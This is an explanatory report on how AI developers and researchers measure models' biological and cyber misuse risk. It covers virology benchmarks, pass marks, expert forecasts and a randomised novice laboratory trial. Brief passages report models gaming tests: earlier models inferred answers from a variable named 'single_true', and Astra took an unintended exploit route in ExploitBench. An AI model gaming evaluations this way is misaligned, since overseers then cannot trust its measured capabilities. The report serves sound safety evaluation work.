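The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety. Virologists who had a PhD or were working towards one wrote and checked its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements about it. The model must select every true statement and no false ones. A model that guessed at random on each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand.

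The VCT's topics include isolating viruses, altering their genes and growing tissue. SecureBio chose methods that could be used in either medicine or a weapons programme, and left out overtly hazardous material. The model never has to handle a sample or detect on its own that an experiment has gone wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another model's results on the text-only questions, therefore treats the VCT as a measure of virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

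SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts to attempt the questions. On average they scored 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds the second figure to 31% and uses it as its pass mark, to represent an expert who does better than 80% of the others. Anthropic instead calls a result notable if it matches the experts' average, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. A score of 25% would therefore be notable by Anthropic's standard but below OpenAI's pass mark. Neither mark measures how much virology an attacker would need to know.

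The choice no longer changes the conclusion about leading models. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, above every expert SecureBio had tested, although the experts often answered only some of the questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports about 54% for that model. In September, Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI reported 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra. These differences mean little, because changes to the test also move scores. When Anthropic updated its version, Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%.

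OpenAI also sets the pass mark at the 80th percentile of experts in two of its other tests for the High threshold. In the remaining test, the pass mark is the score from answering each question with the experts' most common choice.

| Test | Human comparison | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended: fixing errors in published procedures | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
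| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting: obscure practical questions | Experts' consensus answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench: fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With 12 people, the 80th percentile falls at about the third-best score, so a different panel could easily have produced a different mark. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra declined so many questions that it fails if refusals count as wrong and passes if they count as right. OpenAI counts them as right and calls the resulting score a conservative upper bound on performance. The model could not have done better on the refused questions than answer them all correctly, but the bound holds only for those questions under the set-up that OpenAI used.

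OpenAI had no virologists' scores to use as thresholds for the four Critical tests. It surveyed 14 outside experts about three of them and held its own discussions, and it says setting the thresholds was difficult. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. In the test of whether coronaviruses can enter cells, for example, its best result was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

In an older test, which OpenAI has now retired, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to find those that would bind to a target. It wasn't told that exactly one did, but some earlier versions of the model worked this out from a variable whose name included "single_true". Knowing this would raise the chance of a blind guess being right to 20%, and the pass mark, based on a survey of 20 experts, was only 30%.

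### From a score to a risk

Even with a well-chosen pass mark, a developer doesn't know how much danger follows from passing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put this question to 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then revised their estimates for 13 possible advances in AI.

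The median expert gave 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The superforecasters gave similar estimates. The experts' median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. It is strange that this figure is lower, because amateurs who can make a virus are surely more dangerous than a model that can answer questions about one. The gap is small and may be noise, or the experts may have taken a high VCT score as a sign of much broader ability.

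Most participants did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to tests that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with SecureBio. So by the time the results came out, the condition that was supposed to raise the risk fivefold had been met.

In a second survey, experts made the opposite mistake and overestimated how well novices would do with language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without the models. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with models would complete the three core tasks, but 5.2% did. The median virologist predicted 40% and the median superforecaster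 16%, though with groups this small the difference may be due to chance.

Experts thus expected a model to take longer to do well on a written test than it did, and they overestimated how much novices could achieve with a model's help. Inferring one of these abilities from the other is likely to lead to mistakes.

The forecasts of harm varied far more than the forecasts of the trial. Parry and colleagues asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, which is 200 times as much. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably. The participants also saw one another's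 forecasts, so some of the narrowing may have come from copying.

#### A worked example from cyberattack

A smaller study by SaferAI shows where such disagreements come from. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied one step of an attack, in which a criminal group already inside a large company's systems develops and installs malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of completing this step without AI at 25%, and the researchers wanted to know how much a model would raise it.

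The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They chose five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts had to assume it was the hardest one the model could solve and estimate the criminals' chance of success with that model. The experts made a first estimate alone, discussed it in one of two groups, and then gave a final figure, all within 15 minutes per puzzle.

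The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom seven finished. They discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. The remaining experts estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The second range is wide largely because the two groups disagreed. On the fourth puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 60%, 55% and 60%, and the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. The second thought that real attacks consist of many messy, connected problems, and that one can learn little about them from a puzzle. Discussion made people within a group agree. One participant's estimate for the easiest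 puzzle dropped from 75% to 30% after five minutes of discussion.

Everyone had the same benchmark results. Murray and colleagues conclude that more benchmark puzzles of this kind would not help, and suggest measuring the steps of an attack more directly, for instance in trials with people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which converts test results into estimates of deaths from attacks by lone terrorists, also calls for better underlying evidence. Only 11 people, six subject experts and five superforecasters, reviewed its estimates.

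All of these studies are about how much a model adds to what people can do. A forecaster can have a sensible view on that without having one on what the model would do as an agent.

### Failure reassures and success is disputed

People tend to conclude that a model is safe when it fails a test of dangerous knowledge. If it passes, sceptics can object, often correctly, that the test was easier than the real task. Recalling facts about viruses is easier than writing a laboratory procedure, and a model that can write a procedure may be unable to fix it when it goes wrong. Even a model that can help an expert fix it may be no use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. So the testers write a harder test, and sceptics can raise the same objection when a model passes that one.

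This asymmetry is sound when the task is a prerequisite for the harm, as in Karnofsky's argument. It becomes a problem when a developer won't accept costly protections until a test proves that a model is dangerous. Each time a model passes, a new test follows, and by the time a model is dangerous there may be no test left that would convince anyone.

The current system cards show how quickly tests stop being useful as models improve. OpenAI made ProtocolQA harder by turning 108 multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. It is considering retiring two of its four tests for the High biological threshold because models may have reached the top of the tests' useful range, and it has already retired two of its cyber tests for that reason. SecureBio wrote World Class Bio, which has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored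 68% on it, higher than every expert who had taken it.

Tests also go out of use because they were poor measures to begin with. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which the model designs DNA fragments that get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. The test's automatic grader can accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus, and it can reject approaches that might work, so a model's failure on the test was never much reassurance.

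One solution is to agree in advance on a test so realistic that passing it would justify burdensome action, similar to Karnofsky's limit eval. The usual proposal is a large trial in which beginners try to make a harmless virus from start to finish, obtaining the equipment and learning the skills themselves. This would address the sceptics' complaint that a written test is too easy, but it would not test the model alone.

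Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, including at Signature Science, a company that helped to develop some of Anthropic's virology tests. His *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) reviews the field's benchmarks, trials and company policies, focusing on what these evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. A benchmark score may bear on one or two of the step probabilities in SaferAI's formula, but it contains no information about the number of attackers, how often they try or the damage they would do. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that company thresholds apply to capabilities and leave out how attackers behave and the precise path to harm.

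If a developer could show that a model is unable to complete some unavoidable step of a dangerous task, it could set an upper bound on what an agent could do without needing to know how many attackers there are. It is difficult, however, to show that a step is unavoidable.

### What the developers concluded

In 2024, developers could still find that a model fell short of their thresholds for severe harm. That December, OpenAI rated its o1 model below High for biological risk. OpenAI based this rating on test results, but Murray and colleagues observe that it never stated what those results implied about real-world harm.

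A month earlier, Goemans and colleagues had published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which sets out how a developer could make such an argument properly for cyberattacks. The developer identifies the ways in which a model could cause unacceptable harm, derives proxy tasks from each one, and uses the results to support a series of narrow claims, which together support the main claim that the model is unable to cause the harm. The argument relies on experts to identify the ways of causing harm. If they miss one, the main claim can be false even if every narrow claim is true.

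During 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic began adding safeguards without having determined whether their models had reached the relevant capability thresholds. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card treats that system as High capability in biology, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* applies the same classification to the reasoning version of GPT-5. According to gentic.news, Anthropic turned on stricter protections, called ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 while it was unsure whether the model had reached the threshold.

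#### OpenAI's findings on Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It based this on the model's results in automated tests and against well-protected browsers and operating systems, along with further testing by the outside firm Irregular. In one internal test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 software targets, while its predecessor had broken through one. These results are lower bounds on what Astra can do, and a lower bound is enough to support a finding that a model has reached a given level.

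As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology because the model passed three of the four tests in the table above. It concluded that Astra need not be treated as Critical because the model failed all four of the newer design tests. That second conclusion depends on marks that OpenAI calls preliminary and on a list of tests that it knows is incomplete, since it says in the same document that it is working to cover more ways the risk could arise.

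#### Anthropic's findings on Mythos

Anthropic has treated its recent models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. It is harder to decide whether a model can replace a rare specialist, which is Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached this threshold but called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. In September it came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

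This finding is based mostly on people's opinions of the model's work. Experts in biology and chemistry planned catastrophic attacks with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had its safeguards removed, then rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (the level of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has given any of Anthropic's models a 4. The reviewers said the model rarely produced new ideas, overstated what its designs could do and made errors of scale that only a knowledgeable user would catch.

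Another exercise gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Five teams, each pairing biologists with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant pathologists, while the biologists on the other three were all general microbiologists. The pathologist teams did slightly better overall, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the pathologist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise in this scenario. That is close to what the threshold describes, though the task was defensive and ended with a written plan.

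*Review of the CB Risk Determination* agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold, but objects to how Anthropic reached that view. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three judged the chemistry. The review estimates that the human participants in an automated test of RNA sequence design had two to ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model. Anthropic also disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological findings, though it had sought one on automated research.

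Both companies applied strong biological safeguards even though they found that their models had not reached their highest biological thresholds. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* takes this as a sign that the thresholds no longer guide the decisions that matter. It proposes keeping them as red lines and adding earlier warning levels, based on how far a model has eased particular bottlenecks. These levels would make misjudging a top threshold less harmful, but they would apply only to bottlenecks that somebody had identified.

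### Routes that the experts did not list

No one claims to have a method that lists every route. Murray and colleagues call the space of possible risks vast. They sort it by attacker, target and method, then model the combinations that seem most relevant, using established classifications where they can. Existing classifications of cyberattacks mostly record what human attackers have done. In biology, a panel of experts chose the viruses for SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a relative of the VCT, by asking which most deserved concern. These are reasonable ways to choose where to look first, but they don't show how much is missing.

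Astra has already taken an unintended route in a cyber test. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asks it to turn the flaw into a working attack. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from the following year and used that to take control of the program. OpenAI treats this as a sign that the score may be inflated. That is fair if the score is meant to measure how well the model exploits unfamiliar flaws, but an attacker would not care which flaw the model used.

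A companion test, ExploitGym, counts a success only if the model used the intended flaw. That rule is sensible for comparing models on the same skill, but a model that took over the target by another route would score zero. When OpenAI ran a version of ExploitBench limited to flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which the test's designers therefore could not have listed.

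A weaker form of the coverage premise would be enough. The experts only have to think of every route to a harm that the agent could find and follow, not every possible route. If models are poor at inventing new ways to cause harm, a list of the known ways might cover nearly all of those routes.

There is some evidence for this in biology. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would come up with new threats when given short, open-ended prompts. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. Anthropic's reviewers had similarly found that Mythos 5.1 returned to the same design however they prompted it.

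Two experts using minimal prompts are a small sample, and they could count an unfamiliar threat only if they recognised it. They were also imitating a person at an early stage of looking for ideas, whereas an agent can run thousands of searches and simulations before settling on one. OpenAI seems to consider the question open. It has begun testing whether models can invent new methods in computational biology because, according to a passage Turner quotes, scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are "hard to anticipate".

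The premise is most plausible for known biological weapons. Any attack requires obtaining the pathogen, growing it and releasing it, so experts can name steps that no attacker could skip. But those steps may be hard for different reasons depending on who or what carries them out. OpenAI's four tests for the High threshold concentrate on laboratory skills because a novice lacks them. An agent might instead pay a trained technician or write the code for a laboratory robot, a task included in SecureBio's separate tests of agents. A list of tasks based on what stops a novice can therefore include every physical step and still miss how an agent would complete it.

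## Randomised trials with novices

A randomised trial can measure how far beginners get with a model's help, which experts can only guess. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so that the groups are otherwise alike on average, and count how many in each group succeed. In the argument about agents, such a trial supplies the last term in the chain of inequalities, the chance that a person with the model completes the list. A loose estimate of that chance gives a loose limit on the agent, even if every other premise holds.

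### From written plans to laboratory work

In the first trials, participants only wrote plans or answered questions. In 2024, the policy research institute RAND had teams plan biological attacks with or without a chatbot and found no significant difference between the plans. The chatbots had their ordinary safeguards, and refusals hindered the participants. Around the same time, OpenAI ran a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. Access to the model raised the accuracy of answers on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

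Anthropic measured larger effects in later trials. In 2025, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that experts using Claude Mythos Preview earned 64% of the available marks on average, significantly more than the 37% earned by experts with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable. These trials differ too much in their tasks and participants to establish a clear trend, but they showed within two years that the 2024 results were not a lasting limit on what models add to planning.

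Most of these studies were also small. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found too few participants, missing control groups and scoring methods that were not comparable across studies.

Trials of laboratory work are rarer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a basic exercise in genetic engineering. Some had a reasoning model and the rest had only the internet. The pilot found no significant difference between the groups, but a trial that small could detect only a very large effect.

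### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger laboratory trial between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) call it the largest and longest of its kind. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

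The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but not post questions, and network filters blocked AI tools. The model group used versions without the filters that normally stop dangerous biology requests. One of these models was OpenAI's o3. In a post for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), one of the trial's authors recalls that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being assigned to a group.

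The participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping cells alive over several generations, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

Participants received only the objective of each task, with no procedure and no lesson on the equipment. They had to choose their supplies from an inventory that included things they did not need, and they could try as often as they liked. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups together, so the scorers did not know which group had produced each sample.

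| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Hong and colleagues had registered the outcome in the last row in advance as the trial's main outcome. The risk ratio (the success rate with models divided by the rate without them) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore detected no effect of the models on whether participants completed the core sequence.

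The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (P = 0.059). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The main analysis counts as failures the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%. But that comparison is weaker, because people who keep attending with a model's help may differ from those who keep attending without it.

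The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered result.

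They also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group was ahead at every step except the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial, gives the count as 16 steps out of 17.) These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so an early lead carries through to later steps. When Hong and colleagues analysed each task by the furthest step a participant reached, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that the models helped, depending on the task.

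### What the result rules out

Four of the 77 people succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the success rate of similar beginners given the same models and eight weeks. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that about 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks, and the median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted 27%. Both figures are far above that range.

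The trial is much less informative about how much the models multiplied the novices' chances of success. The planners expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed and the forecasters expected 12%, but both predicted that models would slightly more than double the success rate. The confidence interval includes a doubling. If the true ratio were at the top of the interval, models would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 17%.

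This uncertainty comes from low success rates. Active Site points out that with nine successes in total, one or two lucky people can change the result. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial with the same 6.6% baseline would need roughly 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubled success rate, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

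A finding of "no significant difference" can come from a model that doesn't help or from a trial that is too small. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, then use an equivalence test to check whether the data exclude it. They give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety, and recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting it. The Active Site trial easily meets that standard. Its interval ends at a 2.62-fold increase, and about 45 people in each group would have been enough to detect a fivefold increase.

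The choice of five is a matter of judgement. When the forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeed, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. By that estimate, the trial excludes an effect that would have roughly doubled the risk, but not smaller effects that might have raised it somewhat.

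These figures all describe average performance, but an attacker may be more capable than average. The results suggest that ability was concentrated in a few people. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt virus production. If success at producing the virus and at assembling DNA had been unrelated, about 3% of the model group and 2% of the internet group would have completed the core sequence. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the same people tended to succeed at both. A trial could also miss a rare kind of user. If one novice in 200 were unusually good at getting expert help from a model, a group of 77 would have about a two-in-three chance of including no such person.

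The trial also sets a lower bound, because nine beginners completed the core sequence in eight weeks without a teacher, five of them without a model. They worked with harmless materials in a stocked laboratory, which is a long way from making a weapon. But an upper bound requires a record of failure, and the trial cannot provide one because some beginners succeeded. It does limit how much the models of mid-2025 added, on average, to what beginners could already do.

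### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One possible reason that models that beat virologists on written questions helped beginners so little is *tacit knowledge*, the skill and intuition that people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. The Los Alamos researchers write that, in biology generally, a lack of skill holds untrained people back more often than a lack of knowledge does.

Some findings from the Active Site trial fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling. Over the eight weeks, people in the model group came to think the models were helping them less, while people without models came to think they were missing out on more. Those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

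The same records could also mean that the participants used the models poorly, or that the models gave poor advice. Two in five participants in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong supplies.

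#### The reanalysis

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) followed up that last point. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, examined the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before any physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection and a suitable way to join them. This part requires only reading and reasoning, so a language model should be good at it.

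The original analysis recorded that 60 of the 77 people requested materials and 56 of those requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Most people therefore seemed to know what to do but failed at the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces, and another four used the right pieces but the wrong method. The remaining 29 used an approach that could have worked, and they included all 12 who succeeded.

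Of those 29, 41% succeeded at the bench, compared with 21% under the original coding. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper bound because nobody knows how the others would have done with a sound approach. People who chose correctly were probably more careful in general, so the others might well have done worse.

The reanalysis attributes a large share of the failures to bad advice rather than poor hands-on skill. A practical barrier remains, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed to finish. The reanalysis also covers only the people who had models. The internet group completed this task slightly more often, and without a similar count for them, it is hard to say whether bad advice from models hindered participants more than an ordinary search would have.

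How long the trial's result will hold depends partly on why the novices failed. A better model can correct a mistaken choice of materials but can do less about unsteady hands. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but a correct answer given to a researcher does not show that a novice could carry it out.

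#### How hard the practical skills are

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner needs days of supervised practice, or weeks alone, to learn basic manual techniques. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in order, or to recognise a common fault, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

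Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement of the last kind is a real obstacle, but contend that the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it. To show that basic skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter a genetic engineering competition each year. But those students usually have teachers, and the examples involve ordinary laboratory work.

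The Active Site trial tested the claim without teachers, with mixed results. More than three-quarters of the internet group learned to measure liquids to the required accuracy. Over half kept cells alive through several generations, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. These results support Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Far fewer people produced the virus, although Active Site describes it as simpler to make than influenza. Eight weeks may have been too short, and the trial can't show how many more would have succeeded in six months.

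The two sides therefore disagree less about what beginners can learn than about which skills a weapon would require. Public trials can't settle which skills are required, because a detailed answer would mean publishing how to make the weapon.

A model working alone as an agent could have made every planning error in the transcripts, and a better model would avoid them without human help. An agent could also pass some of the hands-on work to laboratory robots. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that agents outperformed the median expert at writing code for these robots, and scripts from one 2025 model assembled DNA correctly when the team ran them on a real machine. Robots can't yet do everything that the Active Site participants had to do, but a trial of human beginners doesn't measure how much of the work robots could take over.

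### The choice of people and tasks

A trial tests the kind of attacker that its participants resemble. Active Site's participants were mostly students, paid an hourly wage and a bonus at the end, which suits a question about ordinary beginners. A determined attacker might be older, more patient or better trained. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from models than complete novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. OpenAI's 2024 trial is weak evidence for this, since its biologists gained more than its students. Hong and colleagues looked for such a pattern and found none, but they could check only the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the others.

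There seems to be no published laboratory trial with experienced biologists. METR says such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices because experts are difficult to recruit, novel research has no established procedure against which to score success, and research that might have harmful uses needs closer oversight. This leaves a gap in the evidence for several of the companies' higher thresholds, which describe help to experts and well-funded teams.

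The tasks are also a compromise, because a trial has to be harmless. Active Site's tasks were easier than a real attempt in some ways, since the researchers had simplified some of the work and participants had a working laboratory and never had to buy equipment, avoid suspicion or join the separate tasks into one project. But participants also could not ask anybody for help or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks, which made the tasks harder. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more, so the 5.2% could be too high or too low as an estimate for a real attempt.

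To check proxies, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers describe tasks along a common set of dimensions and test whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones. They suggest that a proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on those tasks before anyone extends its findings to less similar ones. That is a modest requirement, and going from safe tasks to the harmful one would still be an extrapolation. Most of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed thought that success at Active Site's tasks would correlate closely with the ability to construct an influenza virus. Their opinion is informed, but no one can ethically run the experiment that would confirm it.

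Unlike a written test, a trial with people measures the participants' skill at eliciting the model's ability as well as the ability itself. METR notes that many people are slow to learn how to use a model well, and that outside developers may take months to build tools that make it more useful. Both would cause a trial to underestimate what the same model can do later. This is one reason Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

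More training for participants and better software would reduce the problem. But a trial with highly trained participants no longer measures what an ordinary beginner would do with a chatbot. Researchers have to choose between measuring typical use and the most that someone could achieve, and only the second comes close to an upper bound.

### Results for newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model to the participants' accounts during the trial, and by METR's count four leading models launched in that time. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Developers usually plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, so there isn't time to run an eight-week trial on each one before release.

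METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any particular release, to check the faster tests used in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for LAB-Bench, a set of written biology questions. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so adding another model for the same participants would be cheap. People who can run such a trial are scarcer than the money, and this one took a team of four more than a year.

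Vaccaro and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with a formula that predicts uplift from a new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. To fit it, researchers would need many past trials with data on both uplift and benchmark scores. They have one large trial of laboratory work, and the models in it produced no detectable uplift despite their high scores on written tests.

The 2025 result may go out of date as newer models are released. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. The expired findings were mostly failures that newer models no longer show. Queen and Zou tested models without human participants, so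 their figures don't apply directly to a trial with novices. But the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the DNA task are failures of the same general sort, so they may not persist with newer models.

After learning the results, the forecasters expected slow change. Their median forecast for the model group's success was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. Only a quarter expected more than 7.5% in 2026. Their earlier forecasts had been much too high, and they may have overcorrected.

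Some newer evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In November 2026 Reflection, which makes the Beam model, published a small trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Participants had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous historical virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a model that was already available. They did not know which model they were using. The plans made with Kimi K3 scored 6.6 on average and those made with Beam scored 0.4.

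Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the help people could already get, and the result suggests it would add little to this kind of planning. But participants had to rely on one model and could not search the internet, so the scores don't measure how much either model adds to other resources, and nobody carried out the plans. A score of 0.4 also depends on what a novice could get from an early version of Beam in one afternoon, so it is poor evidence of what Beam could do as an agent.

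As of early December 2026, no completed laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public. Reflection is in the early stages of running trials for more capable models. Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, without waiting for such a trial.

METR concludes from the delay that companies should build their safeguards before a trial shows a need for them. If a trial then finds more uplift than expected, the company can tighten the protections on a model it still controls. METR's schedule of two trials a year depends on the company having that control over the model.

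## The model alone compared with a person using it

Few of the trials with novices also tested the model alone on the same tasks, so when the novices failed, nobody could tell whether the model would have done better without them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift trials include at least three conditions: people alone, people with the model, and the model alone. They point out that when people with a model do well, they may be doing little more than passing on its output. The model-alone condition also lets researchers test the assumption that a person with the model does at least as well as the model alone.

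### How a person can lose a right answer

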